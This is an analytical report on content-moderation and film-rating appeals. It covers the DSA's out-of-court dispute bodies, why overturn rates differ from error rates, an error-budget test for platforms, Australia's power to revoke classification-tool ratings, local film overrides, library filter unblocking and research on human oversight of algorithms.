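The centre reviewed the content in 2,907 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 59% of them. Including default decisions would raise that figure to 88%, but most of the extra cases don't show whether the platform was right. Tech Policy Press (2025) included them when it reported that the centre had overturned the platform's decision in over three quarters of its first 1,500 cases, though it explained that in some of these the platform had failed to provide the content.

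The two main kinds of dispute about content had different results:

| | Removed content | Content left up |
|---|---|---|
| **All decisions** | Nearly 1,800 | More than 3,200 |
| **Default decisions** | About two thirds | About one third |
| **Reviewed decisions** | Nearly 600 | More than 2,100 |
| **Overturned after review** | 52% | 63% |

Much of the difference in default decisions probably arises because reviewers can open a link to a post that is still online, but can see a removed post only if the platform or a user who kept a copy supplies it. As a result, most of the appeals that the centre actually reviewed were for more restriction, whereas film distributors almost always appeal for less.

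### Why the centre could review so few suspensions

The centre began accepting disputes about suspended accounts in June 2025, and they soon became its largest category. More than 5,000 were eligible by the end of March 2026, but the centre received enough content to review in fewer than 150 of them. It overturned the platform's decision in about 35% of the cases it reviewed.

For each suspension, Appeals Centre Europe asks the platform for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. The centre reports that platforms sometimes say they can't find the post, even when the user has supplied all the agreed details for identifying it. Sometimes they send other material of little use, such as the user's profile description. The centre rejects platforms' argument that Article 21 doesn't cover suspensions for repeatedly sharing possible violations.

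Meta accounts for most of the problem. The centre had more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram suspensions, but received the content for fewer than 100.

When a platform does send the post, the review can be straightforward. TikTok suspended a Dutch user over a post praising someone for throwing a brick into an apartment, and the centre agreed that the post promoted violence. In a Romanian case, TikTok had suspended an account for hate speech, but the centre found that the post did not degrade anyone from a protected group. TikTok told the centre that it had carried out the decision. For other suspensions, the centre may need to see more than the last post, because a platform can suspend an account for a minor violation that follows several serious ones.

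A default decision gives the user a formal win but usually leaves the account closed. A platform that stays silent can leave its restriction in force, which a film censor cannot do under *Freedman v. Maryland*. Regulators could discourage silence by requiring the platform to restore the account after 30 days unless it produces evidence. They would need exceptions for cases such as credible threats and hacked accounts, where wrongly restoring the account could do serious harm.

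The centre doesn't accept disputes about hacked accounts, impersonation, copyright or child sexual abuse material, so people with these disputes can't get even a default decision from it. Many of the people who told the BBC about wrongful Meta bans would therefore have had to look for another certified body.

### Objections to the centre

Critics can reasonably question whether an appeal body funded by platforms' fees will be impartial, since it may hesitate to annoy a large customer. About 82% of Appeals Centre Europe's eligible disputes concern Meta's services, and the centre started with a grant from the Oversight Board Trust, which Meta also funds.

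The fees could also bias a body toward users. Users choose the body and the platform pays, so a body could attract more cases by gaining a reputation for siding with users. The DSA tries to prevent bias in either direction. Fees may not exceed the body's costs, reviewers' pay may not depend on the result, and the platform normally pays whether it wins or loses.

The centre's results don't show obvious favouritism towards Meta. In disputes about content left up, it overturned 71% of Instagram's decisions and 55% of Facebook's, compared with 63% of TikTok's and 53% of YouTube's. But the cases differed between platforms, so these figures can't rule out bias. A regulator could test for it by asking a second certified body to decide a random sample of the centre's cases without seeing its decisions.

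A separate objection is that users and campaign groups choose which cases the centre sees. Three groups that campaign against hate speech brought nearly half of the reviewed cases about content left up, more than 1,000 in all, and the centre ruled for them 68% of the time. The 63% overturn rate therefore partly reflects how well these groups choose their cases and can't be used to estimate the platforms' general error rate.

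This selection is less of a problem for the centre's main task. The centre doesn't need a random sample to correct a mistake, and a large set of similar cases can reveal a weakness in moderation. The Slovak group digiQ submitted posts attacking Roma people, migrants and religious minorities, and won 84% of its reviewed cases. Most of the posts were in Slovak and had either slipped past automated filters or never been assessed. Someone who speaks the language and follows the issue can find such gaps more easily than an ordinary user.

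The more serious objection is that platforms may not carry out the decisions. The centre has no consistent data on compliance. In the three groups' cases, it knew of only a handful of decisions that platforms had implemented. The platforms had rejected the others or not replied.

In March 2026, the centre ruled that TikTok should have removed a video in which someone had used AI to make a newsreader appear to give a false report about Russian missiles. The video was still online in mid-April. The centre also ruled against Meta in all 20 cases it had reviewed about racist comments after a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray, but several of the comments stayed up.

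A non-binding decision can still be useful, because a platform may accept it and a user may be able to cite it in court. Regulators can also take it into account, since the DSA lists implementing such decisions as one way to reduce the risks that large platforms create. But none of this helps the target of a racist post while the post remains visible.

Making decisions binding would require platforms to implement them, but it would also give platforms more reason to fight them in court, as the BBFC did over *Manhunt 2*. A small certified body might struggle to pay for the case. The EU could first require platforms to report whether they implemented each decision and, if not, why. This would take little effort and would help users decide whether an appeal is worth a 65-day wait. Platforms, dispute bodies, national regulators and the European Commission are already discussing common standards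 for the system.

### The Oversight Board

The Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds through a trust, selects a small number of cases about Meta's services and examines them in depth. Meta has agreed to follow its rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. The Board also recommends changes to Meta's rules and software, but Meta can decline them. Appeals Centre Europe handles far more disputes and covers other companies, but it rules only on individual cases and does not comment on policy more generally.

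In its 2026 decision on the Instagram user who threatened a journalist, the Board was able to consider his earlier penalties. Meta evidently keeps at least some of the records that an outside reviewer of a suspension would need, although a company can document one account more easily than thousands.

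## What the number of successful appeals shows about errors

The Oversight Board shortlisted 130 cases from its early appeals about Facebook and Instagram, and Meta admitted that it had been wrong in 51 of them, or 39%. The Board called this a "high error rate" in its annual report, according to Law Society Gazette's *Meta’s ‘high error rate’ concerns oversight body*. About the same share of appeals succeed at CARA's Appeals Board. Both figures are *overturn rates*, the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer reverses. The Board picked its 130 cases out of a far larger number, so they can't show how often Meta was wrong in general.

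In the first two years of the Digital Services Act (DSA), users appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms themselves, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The 30% covers only decisions that people chose to appeal, and many people never appeal, so it isn't the error rate for all moderation decisions.

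### Same error rate, different overturn rates

Suppose two platforms each remove 100,000 posts, 5,000 of them wrongly, for an error rate of 5%. Their appeal reviewers never make a mistake. Platform A lets users appeal with one click, while Platform B requires a long form. The form deters nearly everyone who knows they broke the rules, but also some users who didn't break them.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
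|---|---|---|
| **Wrongful removals** | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| **Appeals against wrongful removals** | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| **Appeals against correct removals** | 9,500 | 475 |
| **Overturn rate** | 17% | 68% |
| **Wrongful removals never corrected** | 3,000 | 4,000 |

Platform B's moderation is exactly as accurate, although it appears four times as bad. B also leaves more users without a remedy, so a high overturn rate does not show that an appeal system is generous.

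Let *e* be the error rate, *s* the share of wrongly restricted users who appeal, and *t* the share of correctly restricted users who appeal. With perfect reviewers, the overturn rate is *es* / (*es* + (1 − *e*)*t*). This equals *e* only if *s* and *t* are the same, which they rarely are. The Trust & Safety Professional Association, a body for people who work in moderation, notes in *User Appeals* that appeals lean heavily towards decisions that users sincerely think are mistakes, and that a very easy process attracts more appeals with little chance of success.

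*AppealMod* (Atreja et al., 2023) reports a field experiment on Reddit that produced a real version of this table. In 2022, the experiment randomly divided 880 people who were appealing against bans from r/pics, a picture-sharing forum, into two groups. Moderators saw all 438 appeals from the first group straight away. The 442 people in the second group first had to complete a form about their behaviour and the rule they had broken. The form typically took under five minutes, but 311 gave up. Moderators granted 48 appeals in the first group, or 11%, and 42 in the second, or 32% of the 131 they saw. The overturn rate was nearly three times as high in the second group, although the bans had been assigned to the groups at random. The number of successful appeals was only slightly lower, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

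The success rate depends on which appeals are counted. Automattic, which owns Tumblr, reports that it approved 3,488 user appeals, rejected 3,935 and received 865 duplicates. It gives the approved share as 42%, which includes the duplicates in the total. Without them, the share would be 47%.

### A minimum number of wrongful removals

Successful appeals are a poor estimate of the error rate, but they can set a minimum for it. If a platform admits to 1,000 wrongful removals, it made at least that many, regardless of who appealed. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) uses this fact to build a test of a platform's accuracy target. All three authors work at Meta, but the paper is theoretical and reports no data about Meta or anyone else.

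The test uses four quantities:

- *D*, the number of removals in a defined group, such as automated removals for hate speech in German during one quarter;
- *R*, the number of those removals that the platform reversed on appeal;
- *ε* (epsilon), the share of these reversals that were not true admissions of error;
- *b*, the error budget, meaning the largest share of wrongful removals that the platform declared acceptable. A target of 97% correct removals gives a budget of 3%.

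The platform missed its target if (1 − *ε*)*R*/*D* is greater than *b*. The proof takes four steps.

1. Each reversal belongs to a different removal in the group, so *R* reversals identify *R* removals.
2. A share *ε* of them were not true admissions of error. The other (1 − *ε*)*R* were wrongful removals by the platform's own rules.
3. Wrongful removals that nobody successfully appealed can only add to this number. The true total is therefore at least (1 − *ε*)*R*.
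4. Dividing by *D* shows that the true error rate is at least (1 − *ε*)*R*/*D*. If that minimum is above *b*, the true error rate is too.

The proof holds no matter who appeals. If only confident, well-educated users appeal, the minimum will still be valid, though far below the true number of errors.

In the paper's illustration, a platform removes 1,000,000 posts, reverses 47,000 of the removals and has a budget of 3% for wrongful removals. If every reversal was a true admission, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrongful, which exceeds the budget. Nobody knows *ε* exactly, but we can calculate how large it would have to be to overturn this finding. The budget allows 30,000 wrongful removals, which is 63.8% of the reversals, so the finding stands unless more than 36.2% of the reversals were not true admissions. To dispute it, the platform would have to argue that it had no good reason to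 grant over a third of the successful appeals.

The test can also give an early warning. The number of reversals can only rise, so the platform exceeds its budget as soon as the count passes 30,000, when about 64% of the 47,000 reversals have arrived. A platform heading for 150,000 reversals would exceed the same budget after 20% of them. Regulators therefore wouldn't have to wait for the DSA's six-month window for complaints to end.

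### When a reversal is not an admission of error

The proof is simple, so any serious dispute will be about its assumptions, the first of which is that the appeal reviewer saw the same evidence as the original decision-maker. Under Article 20 of the DSA, a platform must also reverse a decision when the complaint contains information showing that the user's conduct didn't warrant the measure. Meta has promised to let users attach files to their appeals. A shop owner who wins by submitting new registration papers has corrected a mistake, but the first reviewer may have judged the available evidence properly. Better appeal procedures could therefore make reversals a less useful measure of the original moderation.

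Counting successful appeals as errors also assumes that the reviewer applies the same rule as the original decision, and equally strictly. TSPA says that when a rule changes between a removal and the appeal, platforms can judge the appeal under the new version so that they don't have to train staff in old ones. A platform that relaxes a rule could then reverse thousands of decisions that were correct at the time. The assumption also fails if a platform restores posts on appeal whenever it is in doubt.

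The Reddit moderators often granted appeals for another reason. They told Atreja and colleagues that they were more likely to lift a ban if the user apologised or showed an understanding of the rules. Many of the 90 successful appeals may have been acts of forgiveness, which would make *ε* very large. A user who truthfully denied breaking the rules might even have had a worse chance than one who confessed.

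The default decisions of Appeals Centre Europe are an extreme case, because nobody reviewed the content. Counting them among the centre's reversals would make *ε* at least 81%.

Finally, the reversals counted must be reversals of the removals counted. Agarwal and colleagues consider a mismatch the most likely explanation when the test finds a missed target, and recommend checking for it first. For example, a company's list of restored posts may mix successful appeals with posts it restored in bulk after fixing a classifier. Timing can also cause a mismatch. Meta reported in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that a bug had more than doubled its wrongful removals for a very brief period in late 2025. Some of the resulting appeals may have succeeded only in 2026. Dividing 2026 reversals by 2026 removals would attribute those errors to the wrong period.

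A company can measure *ε* by having staff re-examine a random sample of granted appeals under the original rule, without telling them the result. Often it won't need to measure *ε* at all. If the finding holds for every *ε* up to 36%, a rough idea of how the company handles appeals may be enough.

### The same calculation for missed violations

Successful reports also give a minimum for the number of missed violations. Suppose users report posts that the platform left up, and the platform later removes *C* of them on the same evidence and under the same rule. If a share *δ* (delta) of these removals did not correct real errors, the platform missed at least (1 − *δ*)*C* violations.

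Confirmed misses limit the platform's *recall*, the share of all violations that it caught. If it made *T* correct removals and later confirmed *C* misses, of which a share *δ* were wrongly confirmed, its recall is at most *T* / (*T* + (1 − *δ*)*C*). In the paper's example, the platform makes 1,000,000 removals and later confirms 140,000 misses. Even if every removal was correct, it caught at most 1,000,000 out of 1,140,000 violations, or 87.7%. Subtracting the 47,000 reversals from the correct removals lowers the limit to 87.2%. Both figures are well below a target of 95%. Using the simpler figure of 87.7%, the platform would still fall short of that target unless more than about 62% of the misses were wrongly confirmed.

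However, this calculation is easier to get wrong, because *T* has to include every correct removal in the area, however it was made. If the 1,000,000 removals came from one classifier, and a separate system had correctly removed another 2,000,000 posts of the same kind, the limit would rise to 3,000,000 out of 3,140,000, or 95.5%, and the platform might have met its target. Large platforms run many such systems, so an outsider would need a full list of them before accusing a platform of missing its target.

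### Why few successful appeals prove nothing

The test can show that a platform missed its target but not that the platform met it. A low number of reversals may mean that the moderation was good, or that users didn't know about the decisions, couldn't find the form or had given up on appeals.

Sometimes the test can't detect a problem. If a platform allows appeals against only 2% of its removals, it can't reverse more than 2% of them, so it will always stay within a budget of 3%. Agarwal and colleagues want platforms to report such results as "uninformative" instead of counting them as passes. They also want each platform to decide in advance how much of its moderation must be open to appeal before staying within the budget counts as a pass.

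The appeal reviewers may share the classifier's mistakes. If a company trains both to treat a reclaimed slur as hate speech, the reviewers will reject valid appeals and the number of reversals will stay low. Groups that are less likely to appeal also get less protection, and discrimination against them can't be detected from the number of reversals.

A platform has to check a random sample of its removals to learn about the ones nobody appealed. Meta does this to estimate its *precision*, the share of its removals that were correct. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), staff re-review samples of removed content, and sometimes two people review the same item and a third settles disagreements. Meta first published the results in December 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so roughly one removal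 in ten was a mistake. By mid-2026 the figures were around 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

These figures are much better evidence of Meta's error rate than its overturn rate would be, although Meta's staff apply Meta's own reading of the rules. But the budget in the test has to be a fixed promise, because a limit based on these figures would rise with the errors. If moderation got much worse and the sample correctly showed it, comparing successful appeals with that limit would not reveal the problem. The comparison can only expose a bad measurement, such as when a sample indicates that at most 10% of removals were wrongful but successful appeals alone account for 12%. In that case, there must be an error in the sample or the records.

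### CARA's record

CARA has unusually long records on which to try the calculation. In the MPAA's figures for 1968 to 2018, CARA issued 29,791 ratings and the Appeals Board overturned 165 of them, or about 0.55%. If the assumptions held, at least that share of the ratings would have been too strict.

Several of the conditions for treating successful appeals as a minimum count of errors don't hold for film ratings. The Appeals Board hears arguments and comparisons with other films that the raters may not have considered. When a board made up mostly of industry executives overturns a rating by parents, one group of people has disagreed with another, and CARA hasn't admitted an error. The figures also combine fifty years in which both the rating categories and parents' attitudes changed. The board's standard is different too, because it requires clear error and a two-thirds majority to overturn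 a rating, but this only reduces the number of reversals. The minimum is then lower than it could be, but still valid as a minimum.

CARA also never declared an error budget. If it had promised that no more than 0.5% of its ratings would be too strict, the 165 reversals would narrowly break that promise. But if 17 of those reversals were not true errors, CARA would have kept it. The platform in the paper's illustration would have to show that 17,000 reversals were not true errors to stay within its budget.

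The appeals record is even weaker evidence that ratings are accurate. Since the PG-13 category was introduced, distributors have appealed 1% of ratings or fewer in most years. That could be because the ratings were accurate, or because a voting rule discouraged distributors from appealing. The reversals also provide no evidence of ratings that were too lenient.

The MPAA also points to a 2018 survey in which 84% of 1,559 parents agreed that the system rated films accurately. The survey measures general satisfaction, but the raters are supposed to predict parents' views of each film. A better test would be to show parents a random sample of films without the ratings and ask what rating each should get.

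### What platforms would have to publish

The test needs a target that the platform declared in advance, and the DSA doesn't require one. Article 15, in the text published by the Council of the EU (2022), requires platforms to report how many decisions they reversed after complaints, along with indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated systems. Without a declared target, even a terrible result can't fail the test. Meta's 92% for Instagram has the same limitation, because Meta hasn't said what figure would count as failure.

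The EU has improved the reports in other respects. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common template, which the largest platforms had to use for the first time for July to December 2025. It covers much of what an outside checker would need:

| What the check needs | What the EU template requires |
|---|---|
| An error budget fixed in advance | Nothing |
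| Reversals matched to the removals they reverse | Reversals in each reporting period, with no matching |
| Confirmed missed violations | The number of new restrictions after a complaint |
| The method behind any accuracy figure | A description of the method |
| An estimate of *ε* and *δ* | Nothing |

In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy shows how much an outsider can infer from counts alone. In late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in one quarter to 66.6 million. The total number of appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. Davy reasonably infers that Meta unjustly removed at least some more content than before. But removals and successful appeals grew by similar proportions, so the error rate may hardly have changed. Davy rightly concludes that the appeals can't show whether it did.

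If companies had to set a target, a cautious one would promise very little, and with an error budget of 20% it would probably never fail. Agarwal and colleagues suggest making companies publish the target they actually use to set internal goals and explain any change to it. Outsiders couldn't easily tell whether a company had complied, so a regulator would need access to its internal documents. Setting separate targets for every rule, language and product would also be a lot of work, and languages with few users might produce too few appeals for a meaningful test. Still, a company that promised only 80% accuracy would have to defend that number in public, which no company has to do now.

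### Refusing appeals to improve the figure

Any published figure based on appeals gives a company a reason to grant fewer appeals. Suppose the platform with 47,000 reversals receives 200,000 appeals. If it tells its reviewers to be stricter and they grant only 28,000, reversals fall from 4.7% of removals to 2.8%, within the 3% budget. The classifier has not improved, and 19,000 more people have lost posts that broke no rule.

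The temptation to refuse appeals is stronger if the company defines accuracy as the share of removals that nobody overturned. The EU template calls for an explanation of the company's method but doesn't forbid this one. By refusing those 19,000 appeals, the company would raise its reported accuracy from 95.3% to 97.2%. Comparing that figure with the number of reversals would be pointless, because the company used the reversals to calculate it.

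A regulator should therefore investigate any fall in reversals and have independent reviewers check a random sample of refused appeals. The regulator would have to draw the sample itself, because a company could leave out embarrassing refusals. In this example the platform refused 172,000 appeals, and 11% of those refusals were wrong. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 110 wrongful refusals, more than enough to reveal the new policy. Out-of-court bodies already provide a rough version of this check. According to the European Commission, they overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. But users choose which disputes to bring, so this figure doesn't measure the share of all refusals that were wrong.

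## Overriding a decision without waiting for an appeal

An out-of-court body can correct a platform's decision only after someone disputes it. An *override* lets someone with authority over the decision set it aside without waiting for an appeal. This is most useful for mistakes that nobody has much reason to appeal, such as a game rating that is too low.

An override changes one decision, while amending a rule changes how people and software decide later cases. The IARC tool for online games issued 1,944 R 18+ ratings in 2023–24 and 7,501 in 2024–25. Australia's September 2024 rule on simulated gambling probably explains most of the increase, which did not require anyone to override ratings individually.

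Switching a system off is more drastic. An Australian minister can withdraw approval from a classification tool but can't backdate the withdrawal, so the tool's existing ratings would stand and somebody would still have to override the bad ones.

### Who can override a decision

| Who overrides | What they override | Who feels the effect |
|---|---|---|
| A supervising board | A rating from software or an outside classifier | Everyone in the country |
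| A local authority | A national board's film rating | Cinema-goers in one area |
| A librarian or parent | A web filter or an age rating | One reader or viewer |
| A moderator | A machine's recommendation about a post | Everyone who might see the post |

A mistaken override does less damage when it affects fewer people. In Australia, a child under 15 can see an MA 15+ film at the cinema with a parent or guardian. The adult overrides the age limit for that child only. The Classification Board (2026) wants the law to treat parental controls as the online equivalent of going to the cinema with the child.

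### How Australia's Board overrules a tool

The Parliament of Australia's *Classification (Publications, Films and Computer Games) Amendment (Classification Tools and Other Measures)* (2014) created the approved tools and the Board's power to overrule them. A tool's rating counts as the Board's own, so when the Board overrules a tool, it is in effect replacing its own decision. The process has four steps.

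1. Something prompts a check, such as a complaint, press coverage or a request from a minister or publisher. The Board can ask for the film or for footage of the game.
2. The Board considers what rating it would have given. It may revoke the tool's decision if its own rating would differ, or if the consumer advice is misleading, incorrect or grossly inadequate. Consumer advice is the short description of content that accompanies a rating, such as "Mild themes and coarse language".
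3. If the Board revokes the decision, it must classify the work itself. The old rating lapses immediately before the new one takes effect, so the work is never without a rating.
4. The Board publishes the new decision and notifies the tool's owner. Officials can also work with the owner to correct the tool's logic, according to Australian Classification.

The Board can override the tool's decision if it has a different opinion, whereas CARA's Appeals Board must find an American film rating clearly wrong before overturning it. The Board's power is discretionary, so it can also leave a rating it disagrees with in place.

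The Minister for Justice's *Explanatory Statement* (2015) says that this power "is not a review mechanism". Only the publisher, the federal minister and the state and territory ministers responsible for censorship may formally apply for a revocation. One organisation consulted on the rules wanted to add any "person aggrieved by the decision". The government refused because such a person could already apply to the separate Classification Review Board and because it wanted to keep out vexatious applicants. Anyone may still complain and ask the Board to act on its own initiative, but the Board doesn't have to.

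The government also extended the time limit for applications from three months to two years. The tools rate so many works that a mistake in an obscure one can go unnoticed for a long time, and ministers and publishers may depend on the public to find it.

People who classify films and games get more protection than the tools' users do. Under the Parliament of Australia's *Classification (Publications, Films and Computer Games) Amendment (Industry Self-Classification and Other Measures)* (2023), the government can accredit trained people to issue ratings. Before revoking one of their ratings, the Board must give the classifier its reasons and seven days to reply. After two revocations in 12 months, the government may order more training and bar the person from classifying until they complete it. After three, it may withdraw their accreditation.

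The law requires no such notice before the Board revokes a tool's rating. A publisher might want a hearing first, since a higher rating can shrink a game's audience, but it can only challenge the new rating afterwards, at the Review Board.

The limit of three revocations would also make little sense for a tool. At the 2024–25 rate, the IARC tool would reach it in about seven hours. A person who rates a few dozen films a year can reasonably lose accreditation over three bad decisions, but a tool that issues hundreds of thousands of ratings needs a limit based on its error rate.

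The Board can't revoke a rating that a company reuses from a television broadcaster's classification of a film or series, even though the law treats that rating as the Board's decision. Companies gave notice of 1,299 of these ratings in 2024–25, up from 21 the year before, mainly because HBO Max launched in Australia. Only the Review Board can change them, and it reviewed none in 2024–25.

### The revocations of 2024–25

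The annual reports of the Classification Board and Classification Review Board give these figures for the four approved tools. Spherex rates films for client companies, while Netflix and Amazon use their tools to rate their own catalogues.

| | IARC | Netflix | Spherex | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Decisions** | 394,619 | 2,237 | 1,110 | 3,907 |
| **Checked** | 4,621 | 46 | 19 | 22 |
| **Revoked** | 3,841 (83%) | 32 (70%) | 11 (58%) | 7 (32%) |
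| **To a higher rating** | 1,892 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| **To a lower rating** | 300 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| **Consumer advice only** | 1,649 | 22 | 7 | 2 |

The figures for Netflix, Spherex and Amazon cover only thorough checks. The Board looks more quickly at other decisions and checks one thoroughly if it suspects a mistake or the content is of public concern. For the IARC tool, the Board has delegated its power to trained government staff, who did nearly all the checking.

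Almost all of the large apparent advantage of Amazon's tool over Netflix's comes from consumer advice. The Board changed the rating itself in 10 of the 46 Netflix decisions it checked (22%), 5 of the 22 Amazon decisions (23%) and 21% of the Spherex decisions. These samples are too small and too selective to rank the tools. For IARC the share was 47%, so officials considered the rating wrong for about half of the games they checked.

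The accredited classifiers didn't obviously do better than the software. The Board looked briefly at all 2,958 of their decisions, examined 79 thoroughly and revoked 49 of those 79 (62%). It changed the rating in 27 of the revoked cases.

### Why 83% is not an error rate

Officials choose most of the IARC decisions they check because they expect to find problems. They work with the other rating authorities that use the tool to target first-person shooters, games with blood and gore, and simulated gambling. The annual reports acknowledge that this leads to more changed decisions than random selection. It also helps explain why 86% of the changed ratings went up, since officials were looking for harmful content that the tool had rated too low.

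By the Board's own standard, at least 3,841 of the 394,619 decisions, or about 1%, needed changing, and at least 2,192 had the wrong rating. The checks did not cover 389,998 of the decisions. If only 2% of those had the wrong rating, about 7,800 games would still be misrated, more than three times as many as the checks corrected.

The results of one small group of checks are harder to explain by targeting. The Board itself checked 84 IARC decisions, 83 of them for certificates to sell the game in physical form. Most of these checks therefore probably happened because of publishers' sales plans, not because anyone suspected a mistake. The Board still revoked 66 of the 84 decisions, or 79%. Games sold in shops are likely to be larger and more complicated than the average phone game, so 79% isn't the general error rate either, but it suggests that the tool's errors aren't confined to shooters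 and casino games.

A change in the revocation rate between years is also unreliable evidence that the tool's accuracy has changed. Officials revoked 73% of the IARC decisions they checked in 2023–24 and 83% in 2024–25, while the number of checks fell by 13%. The tool may have become less accurate, or officials may have got better at choosing which games to check.

Officials could estimate the error rate by picking games at random for 400 of their 4,600 checks. If the true rate was around 10%, the estimate would normally be within three percentage points of it. They could use the other 4,200 checks on the games most likely to harm somebody.

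### The 2018 Netflix pilot

Australia ran a random audit before it permanently approved the Netflix tool. Australian Classification's *Report on the Pilot of the Netflix Classification Tool* (2018) describes a trial that began in December 2016. For most of the first year, officials chose titles mainly to find faults, and Netflix adjusted the tool in response. They then drew 127 titles at random from 473 recent decisions. Trained government assessors watched each title and recommended a rating, and the Board decided whether it agreed with the tool.

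The tool's rating matched the Board's for 117 titles. It was one level too high for five and one level too low for another five. The headline result was that 93% of decisions were "broadly consistent" with the Board's. To qualify, a decision had to meet both of these conditions:

- the rating was the same as the Board's, or one level higher in a borderline case;
- the consumer advice came from an agreed list and described something that was in the film.

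Under the definition, some ratings that were too high counted as successes, but none that were too low did, because the officials thought a low rating would fail to protect viewers. The tool rated the first part of the Spanish series *La casa de papel* R 18+, which restricts it to adults, and this counted as a success even though the Board thought it should be MA 15+. *Alias Grace*, which the tool rated M and the Board MA 15+, counted as a failure.

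This is a defensible choice for a system meant to protect children, but it hides the cost to a 16-year-old who could have watched the series. The choice also affects the result. The same 127 ratings could produce any of these figures:

| Which ratings count as acceptable | Share of the sample |
|---|---|
| Only the Board's own rating | 92% |
| The Board's rating or one level higher | 96% |
| The Board's rating or one level either way | 100% |

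The official 93% is lower than the second figure because four titles with the right rating failed on their consumer advice. Officials and Netflix had agreed on the definition, so the company helped set the test for its own product. A regulator could avoid this awkwardness by separately publishing how many titles were rated too high and how many too low, and letting readers decide which error matters more to them.

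Over the whole pilot, the Board changed 147 of the 252 decisions that officials audited, or 58%. In 104 of these it changed only the consumer advice, often for reasons of style. For the second season of *13 Reasons Why*, the tool put "Strong" before every item in a long unpunctuated list. The Board used the word once, added commas and removed the mention of sex scenes, which it didn't consider strong. Legally, this was a revocation, the same as if the tool had passed an adult film as suitable for children. Parliament has since narrowed the grounds for changing consumer advice, but officials still revoked 1,649 IARC decisions over advice alone in 2024–25.

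The pilot also shows why a board shouldn't rely on complaints to decide when to step in. The tool made 2,473 decisions during the trial, and the government received two complaints about them, but the random audit of 127 titles found ten ratings that the Board disagreed with.

Amazon's tool did even better in testing before its approval in September 2024. According to the Australian Government, 95% of its test ratings were consistent with the Board's and the other 5% were too strict. In the tool's first year, however, the Board found four titles among 3,907 decisions that the tool had rated too low. That is compatible with a very good tool, but the pre-approval test had found no errors of this kind.

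The Classification Board supports wider use of such tools in principle, provided somebody monitors them, but it opposes making self-classification the default. Its *2026/27 Corporate Plan on a Page* lists inconsistent industry self-classification as a key risk.

### British councils and the BBFC

British councils license cinemas, so they can ban a film or change its BBFC rating in their own area. In 1979 some councils banned *Monty Python's Life of Brian* or restricted it to adults, although the BBFC had passed it for people aged 14 and over. In 1997 Westminster council banned David Cronenberg's *Crash*, which the BBFC had rated 18, from cinemas in London's West End. People could still see it in a neighbouring borough.

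Councils can also be more lenient than the BBFC. In 2007 Bristol lowered the rating of *This Is England*, Shane Meadows's film about skinheads, from 18 to 15, so that teenagers could see a film partly about the dangers of racism. In 2002 *Spider-Man* was rated 12, which at the time barred all younger children, but several councils let them in with an adult. The BBFC had already been testing a more flexible category, and that summer it introduced the 12A, which admits children under 12 with an adult.

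Local overrides give the national board useful information, even though, as critics usually point out, a film's suitability for a 15-year-old doesn't change at a borough boundary. One council's objection to a rating may only reflect its councillors' unusual views, but if a dozen councils object independently, the board should probably reconsider its rule. A council's mistake also affects only its own area, while a national board's mistake affects every cinema.

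A council's override power covers only cinemas, not the catalogues of Netflix and Prime Video, which rate their own content in partnership with the BBFC. A council can decide what its cinemas show because films play in particular places. A global platform could let each community's moderators set stricter or looser limits for their own members, but a post that one group allows can spread to every other group within minutes.

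### Unblocking websites in American libraries

In the United States, the Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000 required public libraries that accepted certain federal funds to install web filters. The filters had to block obscene images and child pornography for everyone, and images harmful to minors for children. The filters also blocked many harmless pages, because the software couldn't judge images reliably and often classified whole sites at once. The Act allowed librarians to disable a filter for an adult with a lawful purpose, and this override helped to decide a constitutional case.

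The American Library Association and others argued that the law forced libraries to violate their patrons' freedom of speech. In *United States v. American Library Association* (2003), the Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three. Chief Justice Rehnquist, writing for four justices, thought that wrongly blocked pages were a minor problem because a patron only had to ask a librarian to unblock them. Some patrons might be embarrassed to ask, but he didn't think the Constitution protected them from embarrassment.

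Justices Kennedy and Breyer supplied the other two votes, and both relied on the override. Kennedy wrote that if a librarian would unblock material for an adult without significant delay, there was "little to this case". He left open a later challenge by adults whose library couldn't or wouldn't unblock material that way.

The dissenters doubted that the override would work this well. Justice Stevens pointed out that patrons are unlikely to know what a filter is hiding, and so can't tell whether it is worth asking for an override. Justice Souter objected that the Act permitted librarians to unblock sites but didn't require them to. His concern proved realistic in Washington State, where a library district would not switch off its filter simply because an adult asked, and instead reviewed requests for individual sites under its own policy. The state's highest court upheld that policy under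 the state constitution in 2010.

The Court therefore upheld the filter partly because of an override that patrons could not insist on. The majority's argument would have been much stronger if the Act had required librarians to unblock lawful material for adults within, say, an hour. Likewise, a platform that defends its classifier by pointing to human moderators should have to show that users can reach one, and how quickly.

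### Does a human override make a machine's decision safe?

Governments often answer worries about automated decisions by promising that a person can overrule the machine. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. They follow bad advice from the machine, reject good advice and struggle to tell the two apart. He also thinks the promise itself does harm, because it makes a faulty system look acceptable and lets its makers blame a junior employee when something goes wrong.

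Recent experiments support the first part of his argument. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations, which they were free to overrule. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no advice or unbiased advice. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants also favoured candidates of that race up to 90% of the time.

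The timing of the advice also matters. In *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process* (2024), Ujué Agudo and colleagues had participants judge defendants in simulated criminal cases. Incorrect AI advice made their judgements less accurate, especially if they saw it before forming their own view. A moderator who opens a post already marked "hate speech, 94%" also sees the advice before forming a view.

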